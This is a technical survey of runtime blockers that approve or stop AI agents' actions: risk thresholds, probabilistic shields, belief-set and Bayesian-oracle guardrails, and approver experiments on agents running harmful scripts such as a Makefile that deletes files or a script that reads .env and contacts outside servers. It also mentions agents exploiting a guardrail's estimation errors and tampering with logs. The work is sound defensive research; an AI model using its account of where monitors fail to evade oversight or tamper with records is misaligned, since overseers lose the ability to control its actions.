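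Doctors make the same choice when they decide whether to order a diagnostic test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises a model, published by Pauker and colleagues in 1980, that has two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests before deciding on treatment between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

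Blockers that skim a script make errors, as medical tests do. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a final test is useful only if its result can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. If a patient is so likely to have tuberculosis that the doctor would treat even after a negative result, the doctor has no reason to test.

The same condition is hard to meet when the blocker's threshold is very low. Suppose a scan finds 90% of harmful scripts and never raises a false alarm. If a script had a 50% chance of being harmful, a clean scan lowers that to about 9%. This is still far above a threshold of 0.1%, so the blocker stops the script whatever the scan finds. To change that decision, the scan would have to miss fewer than one harmful script in 1,000. If the chance was 0.5% to begin with, a clean scan lowers it to 0.05% and the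 blocker can allow the script. An imperfect check therefore helps most with actions that are only slightly too risky to allow.

### How small risks add up

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. If each has a 5% chance of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 actions causes harm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a much stricter blocker lowers the chance to 0.1% per action, the chance of at least one harmful outcome still reaches about 63% after a thousand actions.

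This is consistent with the cost formula. Blocking all thousand actions would lose work worth about 1,000 units, and allowing them would cause about 1,000 units of expected harm, because each action sits on the threshold. If the costs simply add up and one action doesn't change the risks of the next, deciding action by action gives the lowest total. But a company that couldn't survive losing its database cares more about the chance of losing it at all, so it may want to limit the risk of the whole run.

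The simplest way to set a limit for each action is to divide the total allowed risk equally. To keep the total risk of 20 actions to at most 5%, the blocker could allow each action a risk of at most 0.25%. This works even if the individual risks aren't independent. But equal shares can leave much of the allowance unused. If an agent takes 19 harmless actions, the blocker would still stop a final action with a 1% risk, even though the total would be well below 5%.

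*DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guard for language-model agents that takes history into account. It can pass an action, block it, or put it on hold when the evidence is weak or risk has accumulated over earlier steps. This can catch a harmful plan made of innocent-looking steps, but holding actions doesn't by itself keep the total risk below a set limit. Formal verification researchers have studied what guaranteeing such a limit would require.

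### The δ-shield

In the formal work on this question, the blocker observes the environment's true state at every step and is given the probability of every transition. This setting is a Markov decision process, which is the previous section's model without partial observability. Only the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do in each situation, is hidden from the blocker.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed blockers for learning agents that rule out harm altogether. This is too strict where every action carries some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a more lenient kind, the δ-shield. For each action, it calculates the lowest probability of ever reaching a harmful state if the agent takes that action and then makes the safest possible choices.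 It compares this number with the number for the safest action available and allows the action if

δ × (risk after this action) ≤ (risk after the safest action).

With δ at 0.5, the blocker allows any action whose risk is at most twice the lowest. With δ at 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ at 0 it allows everything.

The comparison is relative because an absolute limit could block every action. If every move a robot can make has at least a 40% risk of a crash, a fixed limit of 5% would block them all, while the δ-shield always allows the safest one. But if some action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that has any risk, however small. A variant avoids this by adding δ instead of multiplying by it, so that it allows any action whose risk is at most δ higher than the lowest.

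Jansen and colleagues tested their blocker on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the agent has to eat all the dots in a maze without being caught by a ghost. The blocker looked only ten steps ahead because calculating risks for the whole game would have been too large a computation. In a small maze with one ghost, the blocker raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent never won with or without the blocker. Ten steps were too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent. The researchers also had the blocker loosen δ whenever the agent stopped making progress and tighten it again afterwards. This is a practical way to deal with false blocks, but it makes the total risk even harder to bound.

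A δ-shield limits how much risk each step can add but guarantees nothing about the whole run. Jansen and colleagues point out that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to harm with high probability, because the calculation for each action assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, by Heck, Macák and colleagues, gives a three-step example. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose an action with no risk or one with a 10% risk. The last step carries an unavoidable 10% risk. The total risk is 10% if the agent takes neither optional risk, 19% if it takes one, and 27.1% if it takes both.

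Suppose the operator limits total risk to 20%. At the first step, a δ-shield with δ at 0.5 compares a risk of 19% with the lowest possible risk of 10%, and allows the risky action. If the agent survives, the blocker makes the same comparison at the second step and allows the risky action again. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 27.1%. To enforce the limit, the blocker would have to keep track of what the agent did at the first step. Many practical blockers don't. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a blocker that ignores past risk to keep the calculation manageable.

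### Why no blocker can be both safe and fully permissive

An ideal blocker would keep every agent's total risk under the limit and never interfere with an agent whose total risk was already under it. Heck and colleagues proved that no blocker, even one with memory, can do both in every environment.

Their proof uses an environment with one random event and one decision. The agent starts at a fork, and chance sends it left or right with equal probability. On either side it can then take a safe action or a harmful one, and the harmful action always leads to disaster. The limit on total risk is 50%. Leaving aside agents that choose at random, there are four possible agents:

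| Agent | If sent left | If sent right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 0% | Yes |
| 2 | Harmful | Safe | 50% | Yes |
| 3 | Safe | Harmful | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | Harmful | Harmful | 100% | No |

Suppose chance sends the agent left and it proposes the harmful action. This could be agent 2, which is within the limit, or agent 4, which isn't. They differ only in what they would have done on the right, which the blocker never sees in this run. Stopping the action would interfere with agent 2, so a blocker that leaves every safe agent alone has to allow the harmful action on the left. The same argument for agents 3 and 4 means it has to allow the harmful action on the right. But then it never stops agent 4, whose total risk is 100%.

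As with the two Makefiles, the blocker receives identical inputs in two different situations, but here they come from two agents instead of two workspaces. Watching more closely doesn't help. In this framework the blocker already sees the probabilities with which the agent chooses its next action, but only at the points the agent reaches. A blocker that could inspect the agent's whole policy would avoid this problem, because it could calculate the risk on both sides of the fork.

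The proof extends to every limit strictly between 0% and 100%. It fails at 0%, where a blocker can achieve both aims. An agent with no total risk has no risk on the left or the right, so a single harmful proposal on either side shows that the agent is over the limit. Worst-case blocking can therefore give a guarantee that no blocker with a small risk allowance can match. The allowance makes the problem harder because a total risk of 5% depends on everything the agent might have done, while each run shows only one course of events.

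### Optimistic and pessimistic blockers

A blocker that can't see the other side of the fork has to assume something about it. Heck and colleagues define two blockers that make opposite assumptions.

The optimistic blocker assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices everywhere else. It starts with a budget equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. Each risky choice reduces the budget in proportion to the risk it adds and the probability of reaching that point. The blocker allows what the agent proposes until a choice would exceed the budget, and then allows only the safest actions. It never interferes with an agent that is within the limit. Its safety guarantee is weak, because it ensures only that the agent's actions along any single path are consistent with some agent that is within the limit. At the fork, it allows the harmful action on both sides.

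The pessimistic blocker assumes the agent makes the most dangerous choices everywhere else. It permits only the safest actions until the agent's choices have brought the worst possible total down to the limit. This guarantees that every agent stays within the limit, but it may also stop agents that were already safe. The blocker interferes only when an agent that exceeds the limit could have behaved the same way up to that point. At the fork, it stops the harmful action on both sides.

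In the three-step example with a limit of 20%, suppose the agent flips a coin at the first step to decide whether to take the risky action. The optimistic blocker has a budget of 10 percentage points. The coin flip uses 4.5, so the blocker allows it. The pessimistic blocker starts from the worst total, 27.1%, and requires a reduction of 7.1 points. The coin flip provides about 4, so the blocker stops it.

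Heck and colleagues tested both on four simulated tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem, and two drone deliveries. They used agents that ignored safety, agents trained to be cautious and agents that acted at random. These are the results for the agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%:

| Task | Risk without a blocker | Optimistic: actions blocked | Optimistic: risk | Pessimistic: actions blocked | Pessimistic: risk |
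|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | almost none | 12.5% | 98% | 0% |
| Power management | 47.9% | almost none | 16.5% | 23% | 0% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | almost none | 24.2% | 79% | 0% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 3% | 58.6% | 84% | 0% |

In the corridor, the agent's own risk was already below the limit, so an ideal blocker would have stopped none of its actions. But the pessimistic blocker stopped 98% of them. Across all the tasks, it stopped almost the same share of actions as a blocker that tolerates no risk, so the operator's 20% risk allowance made almost no difference.

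The optimistic blocker let virtually every action through in 27 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit, and the total risk went clearly over the limit in half of them. An agent acting at random in the corridor still had a risk of about 73% when the limit was 5%. This happens because the blocker multiplies each risk by the probability of having reached that point by that exact path, and for a random agent any particular path soon becomes very unlikely. Each risky choice therefore uses almost none of the risk budget, even though there are a great many such choices.

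In the same tests, the additive δ-shield tended to be all or nothing. In the power-management task it allowed every action, and the risk stayed at 47.9% even with a limit of 1%. In the corridor with limits of 5% and 10%, it blocked as much as a blocker that tolerates no risk.

### Saturated blockers

At the fork, the blocker can take a middle course by allowing the harmful action on the left and always stopping it on the right. The total risk is then at most 50% for every agent, and agent 2 can proceed without interference, though agent 3 can't. Heck and colleagues call such a blocker saturated because it is safe, but allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. A blocker that allows the harmful action only on the right is also saturated. So is one that splits the allowance, for example by letting the agent choose the harmful action with a probability of up to 30% on the left and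 70% on the right.

None of these is more permissive than the others, since each leaves alone some safe agents that the others would stop. A saturated blocker provably exists, but the proof doesn't determine which one to use, so the operator has to decide where the agent most needs freedom. For a coding agent, that might mean using the whole allowance on test servers and none on the live database.

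The researchers use the agent's past behaviour to make this choice. They start with a blocker that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's proposed actions. For each one, they calculate the highest total risk any agent could reach if the blocker allowed it, and they add it to the permitted list if that risk is within the limit. The order matters because adding one action early can use up so much of the allowed risk that a more useful action can't be added later.

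With a million logged steps, this removed many of the stops. For the same agents and 20% limit, the constructed blocker stopped 3% of actions in the corridor, 9% in power management, 34% in the small drone task and 26% in the large one. The risk reached 20% in both drone tasks and never went over it. A version that builds its list while the agent is working did almost as well without any earlier log.

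That version has to wait until a run is over before it extends the list. If it updated at every step, it could reach the left side of the fork with the allowance still available and permit the harmful action there. In another run it could do the same on the right side, which would let agent 4 through again. A company running many copies of an agent could make the same mistake if each copy had its own blocker and each blocker used the full allowance in a different place.

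All of these blockers used the exact transition probabilities of their simulated tasks. Nobody has these probabilities for the scripts and servers a coding agent touches, so a blocker for such an agent has to apply its threshold to an estimate of *p* that may be wrong.

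## Theory and simulation: when the monitor's probabilities are uncertain

A blocker with a 5% threshold will allow an action that has a 20% chance of causing harm if it estimates that chance at 3%. It can guard against such mistakes by calculating a range of estimates and applying the threshold to the highest. Scarbro and Mangal do this for agents whose sensor error rates testers have measured on a limited number of examples. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address uncertainty about how the world works. They judge each action by the plausible theory that gives the highest chance of harm.

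### Turning test results into a set of beliefs

One of Scarbro and Mangal's test cases, TaxiNet, is a simulated aircraft that must use a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. A neural network turns each image into a label for how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, but the labels are often wrong. The blocker has an exact model of how the aircraft moves, so the only thing left to estimate is how often each true position produces each label.

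Testers can estimate this by running the network on images whose true position they know, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a label never comes up in 10 images of a given position, a standard 95% confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson) for its true probability reaches 31%. If it never comes up in 1,000 images, the upper limit falls to about 0.4%. The blocker keeps the whole interval for every combination of position and label.

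Each choice of values from these intervals leads to a different belief by Bayes' rule, so the blocker ends up with a set of possible beliefs. It also has a list of the actions that are safe in each state, taken from an ordinary blocker designed for an aircraft that knows its position. Under a belief *b*, the probability that action *a* is safe is

φ(*a*, *b*) = Σ *b*(*s*), added up over the states *s* in which *a* is safe.

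The blocker allows *a* only if φ(*a*, *b*) ≥ β for every belief *b* in the set. With β at 0.95, it stops any action that has more than a 5% chance of being unsafe under even one of those beliefs.

Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states, and its numbers can be applied to the two Makefiles. Suppose the blocker puts the probability of the harmless workspace somewhere between 40% and 60%. A scanner then reports that the Makefile is clean. In tests, it has reported this for 70% to 90% of harmless Makefiles and for 20% to 40% of harmful ones. The new probability of the harmless workspace is lowest when every uncertain number takes its least favourable value:

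(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

It is highest at the other extreme:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87.

The blocker therefore allows `make clean` only if β is no higher than about 0.54. A blocker using the midpoint of every range would get 0.73, and would allow the command at β = 0.7. If the errors in the reports were independent, the midpoint blocker would need four clean reports to reach 0.95, and the cautious one would need six. Running the same scanner on the same file six times wouldn't meet that condition, because it would probably make the same mistake each time.

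### Why the set has to be too large

With two states, a belief is a single number and the set of beliefs is an interval. With 16 states, the exact set is a complicated shape whose corners correspond to different combinations of extreme values. Each new observation can turn every corner into several, so the number of corners grows exponentially and the blocker soon can't track them all.

Scarbro and Mangal's blocker instead stores only the lowest and highest possible probability of each state. These limits describe a simpler set, which contains every belief in the exact set and some that no choice of error rates could produce. The extra beliefs can only make an action look more dangerous than it is, so they can add false blocks but can't lead the blocker to allow an action that the exact rule would stop.

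The simpler set also allows the camera's error rates to change within their ranges from one step to the next, which makes the blocker stricter than necessary if the rates are fixed. Even with these simplifications, a decision on TaxiNet took about 83 milliseconds, compared with 9 microseconds for a blocker that kept a single best-guess belief. A faster version checks a sample of the possible beliefs, but it loses the guarantee because the sample may miss the most dangerous one.

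### Results on four simulated tasks

The researchers tested the blocker on TaxiNet and three other tasks. Obstacle and Refuel are grid tasks from Carr and colleagues, changed so that the agent sees less. In CartPole, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. In all four tasks, a neural network trained without a blocker proposes actions, and if the blocker stops one, the agent takes a random allowed action instead. A run fails if it reaches an unsafe state, and it is stuck if the blocker stops every available action.

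The researchers tried nine values of β between 0.5 and 0.95, with 200 runs at each setting. The table shows the setting with the fewest failures for each blocker, when the sensor's error rates were drawn at random from within the measured ranges. Each entry gives the share of runs that failed, then the share that got stuck:

| Task | Set of beliefs | Single best-guess belief | Latest observation only | Worst-case rule |
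|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 25.5% / 21.5% | 35.5% / 15.5% | 8.5% / 91.5% | 9% / 91% |
| Obstacle | 5.5% / 80.5% | 16% / 52.5% | 1% / 99% | 1% / 99% |
| CartPole | too slow | 1.5% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% |
| Refuel | too slow | 0% / 84% | 0% / 97.5% | too many supports |

On TaxiNet, keeping a set of beliefs instead of a single best guess cut failures by 10 percentage points but increased the share of runs that got stuck by 6 points. Judging from the latest observation alone cut failures further, but only by blocking almost every action, and no run finished safely.

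The worst-case rule did no better. It counts every possible state, however unlikely, and the camera is so unreliable that too many states always remain possible. No support is winning, so the rule stopped nearly every run at the start, and its guarantee of zero failures never applied.

On CartPole, the 82 possible readings almost identify the 82 states, and every blocker did equally well. Obstacle has only three readings for 50 states, so a blocker has to infer the agent's position from its past moves.

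In Refuel, the researchers hid the readings that showed whether the agent had crashed or run out of fuel. With a strict setting, the single-belief blocker avoided every failure but left 84% of runs stuck. A blocker that used only the latest observation, with β at just 0.5, let 97% of runs finish safely, while 3% failed and none got stuck.

### Why a β of 0.95 still allowed many failures

These are the results for the set of beliefs at the three highest values of β, again with randomly drawn error rates. The guarantee is the minimum probability that a run avoids failure:

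| β | TaxiNet: failed / stuck | TaxiNet: guarantee | Obstacle: failed / stuck | Obstacle: guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 43.5% / 12% | 3.9% | 13% / 65% | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 25.5% / 21.5% | 12.2% | 12% / 71% | 7.2% |
| 0.95 | 34% / 26.5% | 35.8% | 5.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% |

On TaxiNet, about a third of runs failed even with β at 0.95. This is consistent with the theorem, because β limits only the risk of each step, and that risk accumulates over a run. As in the earlier example of 20 actions with a 5% risk each, the guaranteed chance of completing 20 steps without a failure is only about 36%.

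There was a real risk at each step because the camera often left several positions plausible that called for different steering corrections. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that most of the remaining failures come from this ambiguity, which no blocker can remove, rather than from the simplified set of beliefs.

More runs failed at 0.95 than at 0.90, which is odd. Chance may explain much of the difference, since each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. When the researchers picked the error rates that caused the most failures, the results were in the expected order, with 35% of runs failing at 0.85, 33.5% at 0.90 and 27% at 0.95. The 25.5% in the first table is the lowest of nine noisy results, so it probably slightly understates the true failure rate.

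The advantage over a single belief may also be smaller than that table suggests. In a further TaxiNet test, the researchers varied the width of the confidence intervals and again picked harmful error rates. With β at 0.9, the best result for the set of beliefs was 27% failed and 19.5% stuck, compared with a best of 29.5% failed and 0.5% stuck for a single belief.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is compared with a stuck run. With β at 0.90, the single-belief blocker failed in 36% of the main TaxiNet runs and got stuck in 1%. Switching to the set of beliefs lowers the failure rate by 10.5 percentage points and raises the stuck rate by 20.5, which is worthwhile if a failure is at least twice as bad as a stuck run. Switching from there to the blocker that stops almost everything lowers the failure rate by another 17 points and raises the stuck rate by another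 70, which is worthwhile if a failure is more than about four times as bad.

On these figures, using the set of beliefs is the best choice only when the operator considers a runway accident about 2 to 4 times as bad as a delay. An operator who considers it 1,000 times as bad should leave the aircraft parked until the aircraft has a better camera.

### Belief filters for continuous control

A robot that moves smoothly through space has infinitely many possible states. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, represent the belief as thousands of guesses about where the robot is. Their filter adjusts the steering instead of simply allowing or stopping a movement. It makes the smallest change that keeps a required share of the guesses, usually 99%, out of the danger zone until the next measurement.

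In one simulated task, a robot has to reach a goal using noisy measurements of its distance from an antenna. The researchers ran it 100 times with each combination of controls:

| Controls | Stayed safe | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Steering toward the goal | 37% | 53% |
| With the safety filter | 98% | 5% |
| With information gathering | 41% | 97% |
| With both | 98% | 95% |

The filter alone made the robot safe but nearly useless, because the robot's position estimate was never accurate enough for it to pass the danger zone. The information-gathering controller first sends the robot to places where the measurements are more accurate. With this controller, the robot could do almost all the work that the filter alone had prevented, while the filter's requirement stayed at 99%.

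In another task, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls. With the requirement at 99%, the robot would not have left its starting position, so the researchers lowered the requirement to 90%. As with β, the guarantee shrinks with every measurement. Over 50 measurements it would fall to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, although the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of the runs at the settings they tested.

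### Judging by the most alarming plausible theory

All these filters assume a correct model of how actions change the world. A blocker for a coding agent may have several theories of what a script or an access token can do, and these theories may imply different levels of danger.

Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of the danger and the member who is right is in the minority, the average may be far too low. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the estimate of the member who is right. But a large committee is likely to include someone who thinks everything is dangerous, so the method first removes members whose theories are implausible.

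The blocker measures a theory's plausibility by its posterior, which is the theory's probability given the data. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then stops an action if any remaining theory gives a probability of harm above the threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wants to use a token it has found to delete a storage volume:

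| What the token can change | Posterior | Share of running total | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web domains only | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Test servers too | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Some production servers too | 9% | 9% | 20% |
| Everything, including backups | 1% | 1% | 90% |

With α at 0.2, the blocker keeps the first two theories and puts the chance of harm at no more than 0.5%. That limit rises to 20% with α at 0.05, when it keeps three theories, and to 90% with α at 0.005, when it keeps all four. Averaging over all four theories gives 2.9%. The blocker is therefore much more cautious than averaging would make it when α is small, but it can be less cautious when α is large, because it then discards the theories that make harm most likely.

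### Why the bound holds

The proof requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, which is the probability the blocker assigned to that theory before seeing any data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the remaining theories, for any action at any step. This holds even though the agent's choices affect what data it collects.

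Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory doesn't increase on average as new data arrive, since the true theory generated the data. This ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a game with no advantage to the player. Someone who starts such a game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Likewise, the posterior of the true theory has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever falling below one-twentieth of its prior.

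With δ at 5%, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior will always stay above α. The running total in the ranking can't exceed 1, so a theory with a posterior above α always stays in the set. While the true theory is in the set, the highest estimate in the set is at least the true chance of harm.

The drawback is that α has to be very small. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of one in 20,000 can be enough to block an action. If the priors are unequal, the operator can't calculate the required α exactly without knowing which theory is true.

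Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for data drawn independently from a fixed source. The blocker multiplies each theory's posterior by that theory's estimate of harm and uses the theory with the highest product. The bound holds once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is needed, and they consider the independence assumption unrealistic.

### The exploding slot machine

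Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which of them increase the reward. The agent learns about the list from its rewards, which also vary at random. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode lasts up to 25 turns and ends early if the blocker stops every arm.

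The researchers ran 10,000 episodes at each of several thresholds. They compared their blocker with one that averages over the theories and with one that is given the true theory.

With α close to 1, the blocker rarely stopped anything and the agent often died. The agent earned more reward up to a point, but with a threshold of 10% it died so early that its reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the blocker stopped almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. Raising the threshold didn't help much, because the estimates of harm were too high. With α in between, the blocker behaved much like the one that averages, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

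So this test doesn't show a clear practical advantage over averaging. The method does add a guarantee, but the guarantee applies only when α is very small, and at those settings the agent could hardly do anything.

Even the cheating blocker allowed many deaths with a threshold of 10%, because a 10% risk on every turn adds up to about 93% over 25 turns.

In simulations where nothing was blocked and the agent chose arms at random, the bound was correct much more often than the theorem guarantees for larger values of α. But for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate below 50%. The correct bounds came mostly from safer arms. A developer who reports only how often a bound holds overall could miss that it fails on the most dangerous actions.

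### What the proof assumes

The true theory has to be among those the blocker considers. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a process like tossing a fair coin. Suppose the blocker considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands tails 90% of the time. As the tosses continue, the blocker will become almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keep switching forever. In the token example, if no theory allowed the token to reach the backups, even the highest estimate of harm could be far too low.

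The blocker also has to calculate the posterior, which was easy with 1,024 theories. But theories detailed enough to describe a company's computer systems would be too large to handle in full, and there would be far too many of them. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior, and they expect finding the set of plausible theories to be much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

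They present the work as a theoretical result with several open problems. One is excessive caution, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. A mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Another is errors in the estimates, which the agent proposing the actions could learn to exploit.

Keeping unlikely theories helps when the blocker learns about harm from a log. One theory may define harm as what actually happens, and another as what the log records. The data can't separate the two as long as the log works properly. With a small enough α, the blocker is likely to keep both. It can then stop the first attempt to tamper with the log, provided that the theory based on what actually happens counts tampering as harm.

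### Later work on the proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a blocker of this kind as one use of a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. It would also consider several interpretations of a safety rule, since an action may be harmful under only some of them.

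Bengio now works on this at LawZero, a Montreal organisation where he is scientific director. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the predictor. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. It uses the predictor's estimate of the posterior probability, which averages over theories, whereas the 2024 bound used the most alarming theory.

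The main theorem shows that, under assumptions about the training process, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that has learned to hide harm. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. For example, a predictor that has never seen the Makefile can misjudge `make clean` without hiding anything. The paper gives requirements for preparing the training data but no finished algorithm.

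### What each method needs and where it blocks too much

Scarbro and Mangal's method needs a complete list of states, the exact probabilities of moving between them, and test examples whose true state is known. The only uncertain numbers are then a sensor's error rates, which testers can estimate more precisely by collecting more examples. Bengio and colleagues' method replaces the single correct model with a collection of theories that includes the true one. It also needs a prior for each theory and enough computing power to compare the theories with the data.

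The set of beliefs makes the blocker block too often when different states produce similar readings but require different actions. More test examples help if the confidence intervals are wide, but not if the readings themselves are ambiguous. Obstacle has three readings for 50 states, so the agent would be unsure where it is even if the error rates were known exactly. A better sensor would help more, as would letting the agent gather information first.

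A blocker that relies on the most alarming theory can keep blocking harmless commands because the data can't rule that theory out. Suppose a theory predicts that an untested command will destroy the database. The blocker stops the command, so the agent never finds out that it is harmless, and the theory may remain consistent with any number of other successful commands. To rule it out, someone would have to demonstrate the command on a copy of the database or show the blocker how the command works.

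Both methods require a lot of evidence when the blocking threshold is very low. The earlier example with a threshold of 0.1% required a scanner that misses fewer than one in 1,000 harmful scripts. Testers would need to run the scanner on about 3,700 harmful scripts without a miss to establish that with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. Even then, the result would apply only to scripts like the ones in the test, and an attacker could write a different kind.

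## Experiments: the same action over a harmless and a harmful hidden state

A test can make a blocker look better than it is if the harmful cases look different from the harmless ones. If every harmful script is called `wipe.sh` and every harmless one `build.sh`, a blocker can get a perfect score by reading file names, and experimenters don't learn how it would handle a harmful `build.sh`. Matched pairs remove this shortcut because the blocker receives the same request and the same proposed action in both cases, and only a hidden fact makes one of them harmful. Experimenters can then give the blocker more information about that fact and see which errors disappear.

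### What a matched pair controls for

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, built 64 pairs of cases with byte-identical tasks, retrieved contact records and proposed replies, but a separate policy permitted the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. By construction, a program that had no access to the policy and always gave the same answer was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and a program that looked up the policy was right in all 128.

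Scoring whole pairs makes this kind of guessing easier to spot. In *ResidualAuth* (2026), a benchmark about permissions that can be withdrawn, a model gets credit only if it judges both halves of a pair correctly. A model that always allows the action scores 50% on individual cases but 0% on pairs.

A test in which the hidden state is always harmless can miss a safety problem. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a home robot that sends a camera stream to someone, with or without the resident's consent. If the resident has consented in every test case, a system that checks for consent and one that ignores it get the same score.

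The two versions must also match in details the experimenter might overlook. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) lists several possible leaks, including an identifier that occurs in only one version, a reply that differs in length or timing, and a readable file that records which version is running.

### Running the command before judging it

The most detailed experiment of this kind tests Caper, Wu and colleagues' system for trying out shell commands in a sealed container. After taking its snapshot, Caper runs the command once and records the processes it starts, the files it touches, its attempts to connect to the network and its output, which the agent doesn't see yet. Caper condenses this record into the report of effects. The approver, a separate language model, reads the report along with the command and the whole conversation so far. If the approver allows the command, the agent gets the output;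 otherwise, the agent gets the reason for the block and continues from the snapshot.

The raw record of a command is typically about 62 kilobytes, most of it routine file lookups, while the report is typically under one kilobyte. The report lists lasting changes to files, connection attempts, output, and any reading of password files or similar secrets. For small text files, it also shows the changes to the text. When a process produces output or tries to connect, the report lists the files the process had already read.

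In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and whose name suggests a routine dependency check. The report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and had then tried to reach outside servers. The approver blocked the command, although nothing in the command itself gave a reason to.

### The dangerous tasks and their safe twins

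Wu and colleagues took 13 small projects from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). In each, the user asks the agent to do an ordinary job by running a tool, such as deploying the project with `./run.sh`. The tool does the job, but it also deletes a file the user never mentioned or replaces its contents with a stub such as `// removed`. The researchers packaged the tool in four ways: as a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a Makefile that starts a chain of scripts, and a compiled program without its source code. This gave them 102 dangerous tasks.

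Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and project files. Only the tool's code differs. The safe version does the job and nothing else, so any block of it is a false block. To check that the pairs had clear answers, the researchers gave two language models the complete code and all the resulting file changes. The models judged every case correctly in 1,224 calls.

A dangerous task counts as harmed if the protected file has lost its original content by the end. This measure differs from the miss rate because an agent can avoid the damage without help from a blocker. With no approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent in these runs was GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

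### More text against observed effects

Wu and colleagues then kept the approver's model the same, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and changed what it could read:

| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
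| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Showing the approver the full dialogue instead of only the command reduced harm but increased false blocks. With only the command, it blocked every safe twin that ran as `./run.sh` or `./tool` and allowed nearly all those that ran as `make go`. Its decisions depended on the form of the command, which is the same in both halves of a pair. With the full dialogue, it blocked fewer of the safe scripts but also blocked half of the safe `make go` commands. The extra text mostly widened the range of commands it blocked.

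To predict the effects, the same model read the command and the files it referred to, then wrote what it expected to happen. The model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe twin with a compiled program. But the approver also blocked about half of the safe twins whose code the model could read, even though the code contained the answer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. The observed report removed most of that uncertainty by showing whether the file had changed.

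The blocker left four tasks harmed when it used predicted effects and eight when it used observed effects, a difference small enough to be chance. Even if the difference is real, prediction also causes more false blocks. With equal numbers of dangerous and safe tasks, it would be the better choice only if a harmed task were more than about 15 times as bad as a false block. If one task in 1,000 were dangerous, a harmed task would have to be more than about 15,000 times as bad.

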